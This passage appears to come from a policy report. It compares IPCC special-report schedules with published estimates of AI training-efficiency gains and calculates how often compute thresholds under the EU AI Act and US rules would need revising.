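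Livingston thinks that following the IPCC's usual procedures, including approval, added to the report's credibility and impact. She also suggests that the controversy arose partly because the request had let a political timetable shape scientific work unusually openly, which made it harder for the IPCC to present itself as detached from politics.

### Two years is not the normal pace

The special report on cities is also a single-topic report led jointly by the three working groups, with four author meetings and three reviews, but its schedule is longer. Governments agreed on its outline at a session in Sofia that ended on 2 August 2024. The decision, the IPCC's *Seventh assessment report (AR7) products* (2024), schedules approval for 15–19 March 2027. That is 959 days from outline to approval, or about 31 months, compared with the 710 days planned for the 1.5°C report.

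| Stage | 1.5°C report (days planned) | Cities report (days planned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline to first author meeting | 136 | 219 | +83 |
| First author meeting to first review | 147 | 221 | +74 |
| Three reviews | 168 | 171 | +3 |
| Two redrafting periods | 196 | 306 | +110 |
| Last review to approval session | 56 | 37 | −19 |
| Approval session | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Total | 710 | 959 | +249 |

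The 1.5°C report was faster than the cities report because the panel assembled its authors sooner and gave them less time to write. Reviewers have almost the same amount of time in both plans. Nominations took about six weeks for each report, but choosing authors took nearly 13 weeks for the cities report, compared with seven for the 1.5°C report. The cities team then waited more than 11 weeks for its first meeting, compared with five for the 1.5°C team.

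The cities report has a broader subject, which may justify some of the extra writing time. Its outline covers topics from flood risk and housing to finance and colonialism, and it calls for Indigenous knowledge and the experience of city officials as well as academic research. The report also has no equivalent of the 2018 summit. An IPCC (2024) scoping document records that in January 2024 governments confirmed a date of early 2027. The report will take about 38 months from that confirmation, within the informal group's estimate of three to three and a half years for a special report. The 1.5°C report took 30 months from the comparable point, the acceptance in April 2016.

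Two reports are a small sample, and the sixth cycle's other two special reports don't resolve the uncertainty. Governments approved their outlines in March 2017 and expected the reports sometime in 2019, a range of 21 to 33 months. Still, the 1.5°C report took almost two years after the outline, even with an agreed deadline, extra money and a burst of new research. A planner who wanted an IPCC special report on a new subject would be safer allowing two and a half years.

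The cities report has kept to its dates so far. More than 100 researchers from 56 countries were due to hold their fourth and last author meeting in Bhopal on 3–7 August 2026, as planned, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *IPCC samlar forskare inför ny rapport*. The schedule is tightest at the end, when authors will have 37 days between the last government comments and the approval session. That is nearly three weeks less than the team whose revised summary reached delegates the day before their session had.

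## How fast do efficiency gains erode a compute threshold?

The examples so far assume that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. Most published estimates of the efficiency gain are higher than this twofold rate, but they range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, a threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a sixtyfold gain would reduce it to about 1.7 × 10^23. The estimates differ partly because data are limited. But researchers have also measured different things, some of which have little bearing on a limit meant to keep a capability out of reach.

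### Effective compute

Researchers describe better training methods as if they were extra compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho for a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives the basic formula:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method needs 10 units of compute to match what an old one did with 30, the efficiency gain is a factor of 3. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the old one.

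Efficiency gains are usually called algorithmic progress, although they come from better training data as well as better algorithms. Ho compares two OpenAI models released about five years apart, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. They used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He converts the extra points into compute using how much scores rose with compute among other GPT models, and estimates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

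A proper estimate needs the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Developers often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top scores on most tests, so few tests can compare models released many years apart. Researchers have dealt with these gaps in three main ways.

### Fitting a curve to past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the figure that most later work starts from. They used a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

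L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit the other constants to data on real models.

To bring in progress, the team replaced N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, which grow exponentially with the year Y:

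N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Efficiency gains let a recent model perform like a larger model from an earlier year that was trained on more text. If these gains multiply the effective number of parameters (N) by e^a and the effective number of training tokens (D) by e^b each year, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(a + b) each year, since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

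A 2024 study led by Ho found that the efficiency of models from 2012 to 2023 rose about threefold a year, so the compute requirement halved roughly every eight months. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the annual gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The study's equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has argued that this could bias the result badly in either direction. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's review that growth might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated.

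Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the shortage of long-lived tests by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model's score depends on how far its capability is above or below that difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took some of the same tests. The team modelled capability C as

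C = k × log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose.

Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the yearly gain was a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The possible values run from 1 to 50, mostly because k was estimated from twelve models in three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Using LLaMA 1 alone gives a factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The team was suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

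### Comparing models with equal scores

A more direct approach is to pick a score and track how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this with models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The work was for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. The median gain across score levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

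Estimated gains at individual levels ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The top figure is not credible. The method always follows the model that used the least compute at each level, so one compute estimate that is far too low can set the whole trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold because of errors in the database.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba makes the result more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on the tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about fortyfold a year. But two models chosen because they were unusually efficient can't establish a general trend.

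One critic argued in the comments that two notoriously inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had inflated the result by making later models look more efficient by comparison. Scher removed both and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average, and the critic withdrew that objection. Their forecasts were also close. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a leading open model would fall twentyfold in a year, and the critic predicted a fall of about thirteenfold.

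Ho and colleagues had run much the same analysis as a check on their main result. They found a median gain of about tenfold a year, with values ranging from twofold to 400-fold, but considered it unreliable because they had so little data. Scher replied that their main method depended on even fewer models, at least for the crucial value of k. Both criticisms are right, so it helps that other researchers have trained the models themselves instead of relying on historical records.

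### Retraining old and new methods

Retraining models lets researchers control the compute and change one thing at a time. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example from 2020, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. The measured gain depends on the performance target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so progress looks small, but they may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from better methods.

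Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, applied this approach to language models. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and swapped out its improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

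That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated that all improvements together gave a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been about twentyfold.

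This is better evidence about causes than the historical comparisons can offer, but the headline figure depends on a very large extrapolation. The team estimates the gain at a level of compute more than 10,000 times that of its largest experiments. The experiments also covered only methods known by 2023 and left out the reasoning models that followed.

Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate depend on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger, identically built Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year simply because they were getting larger, while their advantage over earlier Transformers would not grow at all. A fast historical rate therefore does not guarantee that today's methods will keep improving as quickly, so a threshold may not need to keep falling at the historical pace.

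*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports a larger side-by-side comparison. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest dataset alone raised compute efficiency twelvefold, and the newest recipe alone raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the roughly 44-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects.

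Their rate is the lowest of the recent estimates, for reasons they mostly explain. The runs were tiny by current standards, the tests were fairly easy, and some improvements only help in larger models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a somewhat higher rate for another modest target. They report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

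| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods behind the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Least compute to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | – |
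| Patel and Han | Retrained models, 2019–2025, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, with all training included | 10× | 2–50× |

Patel and Han's range is narrow because they measured the gain precisely in small models. It does not show whether a model trained with a million times more compute would have the same gain, so the narrow range does not make theirs the most reliable estimate for a threshold.

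### Why the figures differ

Scher separates catching up from advancing the frontier. Catching up means matching an existing model's capability with less compute than that model needed, while advancing the frontier means using better methods to reach capabilities no model has yet. Catching up is easier to measure. It may well also be faster, because later developers know the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can often use the leader's model to train their own.

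Distillation is the clearest case of that last advantage. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", or has the teacher write training material for it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The compute figure for a student usually excludes compute used for the teacher, so it overstates the efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, while Scher kept them in. This difference probably explains less of the gap than one would expect, because developers rarely disclose distillation and Ho and colleagues got similar results with the distilled models included.

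Data quality helps explain why the rates are so high. At tenfold a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a broadly similar design, and changes in design can hardly account for that. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the improvement came from training data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and material written for training. Patel and Han found support for this in small-scale retraining experiments, but they warn that careful filtering may help large models less, since these can learn from mediocre text without running out of capacity.

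The choice of benchmark can raise or lower the estimated rate of efficiency gains. Developers tune new models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so later models may look better than they are. The index that Scher used also gives heavy weight to tasks such as operating software, which few developers had in mind two years earlier. Patel and Han used easier questions and say that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need a rate for that specific capability, which none of these studies provides.

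Most estimates also miss much of post-training, when developers refine a model after its initial training on general text (pre-training). Published data on post-training compute are too sparse to show a trend. The main figure for this stage comes from the AI company Anthropic, which informally put the gain at threefold a year without giving its reasoning. Multiplied by a threefold gain from pre-training, that would make ninefold a year, close to Ho's guess of 10. The match is weak evidence, since Anthropic's figure is unexplained and Ho's is a guess.

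Some sources make the evidence look more settled than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) lists three figures that agree closely but have different bases: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is for pre-training, the fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a personal guess, and the threefold a year comes from a study of the falling price of running models. Reviews also reuse old estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year based on a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts the sixfold figure from the year before.

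### The rate that matters for a capability limit

A limit meant to keep an existing capability from spreading should follow the catch-up rate, because the regulator wants to know how little compute the next developer will need to reach that capability. The danger is the same whether that developer saves compute through a better algorithm, better data or distillation. The most efficient developer matters more than the average one, because the limit fails if even one model reaches the capability with less compute than the limit.

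For recent models, the best-supported catch-up rate is roughly ten- to twentyfold a year. Scher's median and overall guess fall in that range, as do the critic's forecast and the median from Ho and colleagues' check. These four estimates share data and weaknesses, so they don't independently confirm one another. They are also all based on benchmark scores, so they are probably somewhat too high for real-world abilities. Threefold a year remains plausible as a slow case, but it is a poor central estimate now that post-training accounts for so much of the efficiency gain.

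If a limit is meant to stop anyone from reaching a capability for the first time, the frontier estimates of six- to ninefold are a better guide, although nobody can check them against a model that doesn't exist. Developers have no model with that capability to distil from and no proof that the goal is possible, so they lack some of the advantages of catching up. If one developer reaches the capability, legally or not, the faster rate applies to everyone who can get access to its model. Restricting access could slow the spread. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly stopped OpenAI's employees from using its Claude models.

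*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also written at MIRI, uses a range of three- to sixtyfold to show two ways such a limit can fail. Developers in monitored data centres may be able to train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, in which case governments have to lower it. Others may be able to train one on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. Lowering the limit does little about this second problem, because inspectors also have to find and check smaller groups of chips.

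### Capability that the count leaves out

How much capability a threshold allows depends on which compute the rule counts, as well as on the efficiency gain. According to a recital in the EU's AI Act, which helps to interpret the law, the cumulative total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The recital does not mention the compute that someone else used to train a teacher model that generates such data. A developer could therefore count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers but leave out the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

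Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much and many companies might fine-tune the same model. In the largest case they knew of for a language model, fine-tuning used 14% as much. Their advice is harder to defend now that developers do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company, spent 2.6 million US dollars on this stage for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Of that, 43.8% went on the attempts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on scoring the attempts. A rule that counted only the updates would leave out more than half of the spending on this stage.

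The compute used for inference-time scaling is even harder to count, because users and other companies may provide it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, depend on this kind of scaling. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with just under a limit of 10^25 FLOP could therefore match an ordinary model trained with almost 10^26 FLOP.

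On many tests, scores rise by roughly equal steps each time the amount of reasoning is multiplied by the same factor, so each further gain from this substitution takes more computing than the last. The critic of Scher's estimate argued that a training-only comparison ignores this extra computing and so makes recent models look too efficient. Scher answered that the expense hardly matters for the worst risks, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about 24 dollars each. For a limit on dangerous capability, Scher has the better argument as long as costs stay anywhere near that level, because a bill of a few hundred dollars won't deter a criminal group.

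If models were much more expensive to run, the hardware might limit misuse. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of reasoning may require large clusters that governments already monitor. But a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, so a patient group may not need a large cluster. Lowering the training limit wouldn't take an existing model away from such a group.

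### Is AI speeding up the gains?

The yearly efficiency gain may itself be rising, because AI systems now help to write code and run experiments for AI research. Ho and colleagues found that from around April 2024 the capabilities of the best models improved almost twice as fast as before. But their scale measures the combined effect of compute and methods, and the change came shortly before developers introduced reasoning models, which could explain it without any automation of AI research. Their detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that contained none.

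Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI research could keep accelerating through this feedback alone, without more people or computing power. In their model, that would require each one-point rise on Epoch's index of capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated the actual effect at about 9% since coding agents arrived. So AI probably speeds up research, but too little for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also found that the effect had been growing, and did not rule out that it could reach 15% soon.

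Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many interdependent tasks, so AI systems have to become both able to do more of them and cheaper to run. Progress sustains itself only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty around each, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of his simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Predicting whether efficiency gains will accelerate therefore depends mainly on knowing their rate, which is disputed.

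There are good reasons to expect smaller gains. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and many ideas need large experiments that automated researchers can't run without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that past estimates come from years when developers were rapidly increasing compute, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from scale. If most gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might achieve surprisingly little.

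That argument is weaker where the gains come from data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in datasets were the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. Automated researchers might also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. In Epoch AI's review, Ho says his reading made him think a runaway acceleration less likely, but he still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year once AI does the research. In that case, a panel that correctly measured the yearly gain at its evidence cut-off and assumed it would hold could be badly wrong by the time it reached a decision.

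## How often would a compute threshold need revising?

If a regulator wants a limit on training compute to stay within a factor of ten of the level that would catch a particular capability, it has about nine to twelve months from the cut-off date for the evidence to decide on a new limit. This assumes that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls ten- to twentyfold a year, the best-supported range for recent models. If the regulator can accept only a factor of two, it has about three months.

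### From a yearly rate to a deadline

A limit is least accurate just before regulators replace it. If the required compute falls by a factor of *g* a year, the drift by then is

worst-case drift = *g*^(evidence lag + revision interval)

with both times in years. If regulators will tolerate a drift of at most *k*, taking logarithms gives the longest time they can allow:

evidence lag + revision interval ≤ ln *k* / ln *g*

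For example, with a sixfold gain and a tolerance of 2, the longest total is 0.69 / 1.79 = 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. If a panel's evidence were two months old at each decision, the panel would have to decide again within 2.6 months.

The table applies the formula to four of the published rates: the slow case of threefold a year, the sixfold estimate for the most capable models, and Scher's two catch-up figures of 16 and 60. The results assume that each rate stays constant.

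| Efficiency gain per year | Months until drift reaches 2 | Months until drift reaches 10 | Drift over 710 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 | 25 | 8 |
| 6× | 4.6 | 15 | 33 |
| 16× | 3.0 | 10 | 220 |
| 60× | 2.0 | 6.7 | 2,900 |

The last column uses the 710 days planned between outline and approval for the 1.5°C report. At a sixfold annual gain, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 over that period, a factor of 33, to keep catching the same capability. A panel that began each new report on the day it approved the last would do worse than the column suggests, because the 710 days would include only the interval between revisions and not the evidence lag. With a six-month lag, the factor would be about 80.

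The dispute over rates affects the schedule less than it affects the limit itself. A sixtyfold rate is twenty times a threefold rate, but it shortens the deadline only to about a quarter as long, because the deadline depends on the logarithm of the rate. A panel could therefore choose how often to meet before researchers agree on the rate. To keep drift below tenfold, it would have roughly six months to two years across all the rates in the table.

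The choice of tolerance has a similar effect. Raising it from 2 to 10 gives regulators 3.3 times as long between revisions, whatever the rate. The formula doesn't determine which tolerance to choose, but there are reasons to think 2 is too strict for a threshold used as a filter. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp line. A model slightly below the line is about as risky as one slightly above it. The European Union and the United States also chose first thresholds a factor of ten apart, 10^25 and 10^26, so a tolerance of 2 would imply a precision that neither had.

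An outright cap calls for more caution, so regulators could build in a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest an allowance of about an order of magnitude for later improvements to finished models, and the same idea works for training efficiency. A regulator who sets the limit ten times lower than the evidence supports can wait until drift reaches 10 before the limit becomes too loose. The deadline is the same as in the table, but the limit starts out ten times too strict instead of ending up ten times too loose. In the meantime, companies with harmless models have to comply with rules meant for dangerous ones, or can't train their models at all.

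### More meetings can't make up for old evidence

If the evidence lag alone is longer than ln *k* / ln *g*, no revision interval is short enough. Assuming a sixfold gain each year, a panel that met every week but always used evidence six months old would be off by a factor of 2.4 at every meeting, and so would never get within a factor of 2.

The next table shows how much time the evidence lag leaves for the revision interval if regulators tolerate a drift of 10.

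| Evidence lag | Longest interval at 3× | At 6× | At 16× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 months | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 22 months | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 19 months | 9 months | 4 months | Under 1 month |
| 12 months | 13 months | 3 months | Impossible | Impossible |
| 24 months | 1 month | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The 1.5°C report could use papers that journals had accepted until about six months before its approval. With a lag that long, a panel facing a sixteenfold gain would have to revise its threshold every four months. At that rate, papers submitted to a journal a year before the decision would already be too old, even if the panel met every day.

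Regulators have to subtract any delay between a decision and the day it takes effect from the intervals in the table. If lawyers need three months to turn a panel's number into a binding rule, each interval is three months shorter.

Regulators could shorten the lag by testing models directly rather than waiting for published papers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, suggests using capability tests to recalibrate the compute threshold over time, though it does not recommend them as the main trigger for a pause because they can miss unknown risks. If testers found a worrying capability in a model trained with a tenth of the permitted compute, regulators would know at once that the limit was too high, without having to agree on a yearly rate.

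### Setting the number for a future date

So far, each panel has set the limit that was right on the day its evidence ended. It could instead estimate how far the required compute will have fallen by some later date and set the limit for that date. The limit would then be off only by the error in the forecast, rather than by the whole fall in required compute. If the panel assumes that required compute falls by a factor of *f* each year and it actually falls by a factor of *g*, the limit is off by a factor of (*g*/*f*)^*t* after *t* years.

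The table shows what happens if a panel assumes a sixfold gain and sets a limit for two years after its evidence cut-off.

| Actual gain per year | Limit without a forecast | Limit with a sixfold forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 times too high | 9 times too low |
| 3× | 9 times too high | 4 times too low |
| 6× | 36 times too high | Correct |
| 16× | 256 times too high | 7 times too high |
| 60× | 3,600 times too high | 100 times too high |

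The forecast helps at every rate in the table except the lowest. A forecast brings the limit closer to the right level if the assumed rate is less than the square of the actual rate, so a sixfold forecast helps only if the actual rate is above about 2.4. The two studies that retrained old and new language models found lower rates, 1.57 and 2.1. If those rates applied to the capability in question, a sixfold forecast would move the limit further from the right level.

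A panel could also publish a schedule that lowers the limit a little every month, and correct the schedule at each review. If the schedule assumed a sixfold annual gain and the actual gain was sixteenfold, the error would take about 28 months to reach a factor of 10, compared with 10 months for a fixed limit. If the actual gain was threefold, the limit would become too strict, but the error would take about 40 months to reach the same size. Even with a sixtyfold gain, it would take a year. A review every two years might therefore be adequate for a falling limit, though it looks far too infrequent for a fixed one.

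This depends on the rate staying fairly steady, which automated AI research could prevent, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A panel that relied on a schedule would need a way to replace it between regular reviews.

Heim and Koessler describe another kind of automatic threshold, which regulators could set at the training compute of whichever model used the most, or an order of magnitude below that model's compute. Such a rule needs no forecast and keeps the number of regulated models small. But it would be useless as a cap, because a developer could raise everyone's limit by training the largest model yet.

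Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, although a threshold based on it might need revising less often because it already includes efficiency gains. Researchers disagree on which measure of performance to use and when in a model's development to apply it, and outsiders may need a company's confidential information to check the result. As with other capability tests, the measurement also can't be made until the model exists.

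### Does the limit have to fall that fast?

The deadlines are based on a limit that falls as fast as efficiency improves. That is the fastest it would need to fall, and it could fall more slowly if better defences made the same capability less dangerous. For instance, if banks and hospitals fix their software, an attacker may need a better model to do the same damage.

Better defences could slow the drift a lot. Suppose that each year they double the compute needed to train a model that can do a given amount of harm, before counting efficiency gains. A sixfold annual efficiency gain would then cut the compute needed only threefold, and drift would take 25 months to reach 10 instead of 15. If defences raised the compute needed sixfold each year, the threshold would not have to move.

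But no one has measured such a rate, and there is little reason to expect it to be steady. Heim and Koessler say that AI may help defenders less than, as much as, or more than it helps attackers. The number of people who want to cause harm, and their ability to do it, can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Regulators have to check whether defences have improved, and if the threat has grown instead, they need to find out quickly. Better defences are therefore a good reason to cut the threshold by less, but not to review it less often.

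*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time so that it applies only to a small number of the most advanced systems. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fixed threshold meant to track the largest models would be too low by a factor of 2 after six months and by a factor of 10 after 20 months. The threshold would need to be raised regularly, though less often than a cap would need to be lowered under most estimates of efficiency gains.

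Supporters of a rising threshold don't always mention that it would exempt increasingly capable models. If the threshold rises fourfold a year and methods become six times more efficient each year, the effective compute of a model just under the threshold grows 24-fold a year. Regulators would soon stop looking at new models with the capabilities that led them to set a threshold. That might be acceptable if those capabilities turned out to be harmless or if other rules covered them. It would make little sense for help with making biological weapons, which does not become safer because a more advanced model exists.

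Heim and Koessler explain that cheaper computation does not change how capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is, but it lets more companies afford to train one. Efficiency gains also let smaller companies and universities train capable models. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up with these gains, they bring many more of these developers under the rules and need more staff to supervise them. Regulators can avoid this by raising the threshold, but they then accept more risk.

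Frequent changes would burden even large companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. A limit that changed every three months would change two to four times for every run. A company might buy chips for a run that was legal at the time, spend months preparing it, and then find that a new limit had made it illegal before it could start.

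Regulators could let a developer finish any run that was legal when it began, provided it ended within a fixed time. They could also announce cuts in advance, which is another advantage of a falling schedule. Both options have drawbacks, since a developer could start a large run the day before a cut, and a schedule set in advance might be wrong. But the rules would affect few companies at first, and those companies already have to plan around new chips and methods.

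Frequent cuts are easier to defend for a threshold that triggers tests than for one that prohibits training. Under the AI Act, a company whose model crosses the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk, so a threshold that is too low mostly wastes time and money. A company can't make that case for a model it isn't allowed to train.

Governments might also slow the gains. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. If such restrictions cut the yearly gain from sixteenfold to threefold, drift would take 25 months to reach 10, up from 10 months. The number of people who can advance the most capable models is still fairly small, so a government might struggle to hire many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

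Enforcement would still be difficult. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but they could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research, restrictions on people would achieve much less. A ban on new research also would not stop developers from adopting methods already published. Catch-up gains might therefore continue for some time after the ban, so regulators could not safely slow their reviews as soon as it took effect.

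The most fundamental objection is that regulators should not rely on a compute number at all. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. On this view, even monthly revisions would not make compute a good proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how regulators use thresholds, which is mostly as a first filter.

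That reply works for today's laws, but it does less for a cap. Revision also can't correct for everything that the count leaves out. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways for a developer to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding a model
- spending more compute each time the model answers

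*Beyond Training* found that none of the existing regimes it compared attaches any duty to that last kind of compute. Regulators could lower the training threshold to allow for it, but they would have to guess how much extra computation a user might buy. They would leave the gap open if they lowered the threshold too little, or cover many models that no one would ever run that way if they lowered it too much.

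The case for frequent reviews is stronger than the case for equally frequent cuts to the threshold. Even if any of the objections except Hooker's is right, someone still has to check regularly what developers can do with a given amount of compute. A regulator could check every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but change the threshold only when the error is large enough to matter.

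### What existing rules provide

The European Union has the most detailed procedure. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must change the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". It does so through a delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law without sending the whole law back to the legislature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this as an example of how to let regulators revise a threshold quickly.

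According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission first consults experts named by the member states. After adopting the change, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The change takes effect only if neither objects, but it can take effect before the period ends if both say they won't object.

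| Efficiency gain per year | Drift during a 3-month objection period | Drift during 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 16× | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60× | 2.8 | 7.7 |

At a growth rate of sixteenfold a year, the ordinary objection period alone would use up a tolerance of 2, leaving no time to gather evidence, consult experts and draft the change. With a tolerance of 10, even the longer period would leave some time for that work at every rate in the table, though very little at sixtyfold. The Commission could also set the threshold at the level it expects to be right when the change takes effect. The procedure is therefore workable for a threshold used as a filter, but slow for one used as a tight cap.

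The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time. Because the Commission doesn't need their active agreement, a divided Council can't easily hold up a revision the way a single government can in the IPCC.

The Act's weakness is the word "necessary", which sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. A separate article requires a yearly review, but according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, this covers the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. A broader evaluation of the Act is due by August 2028 and every four years after that, which would be far too seldom for the compute threshold.

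The American approach was looser still. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order, as quoted by Heim and Koessler, required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. It did not define "regular". The thresholds were unchanged when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

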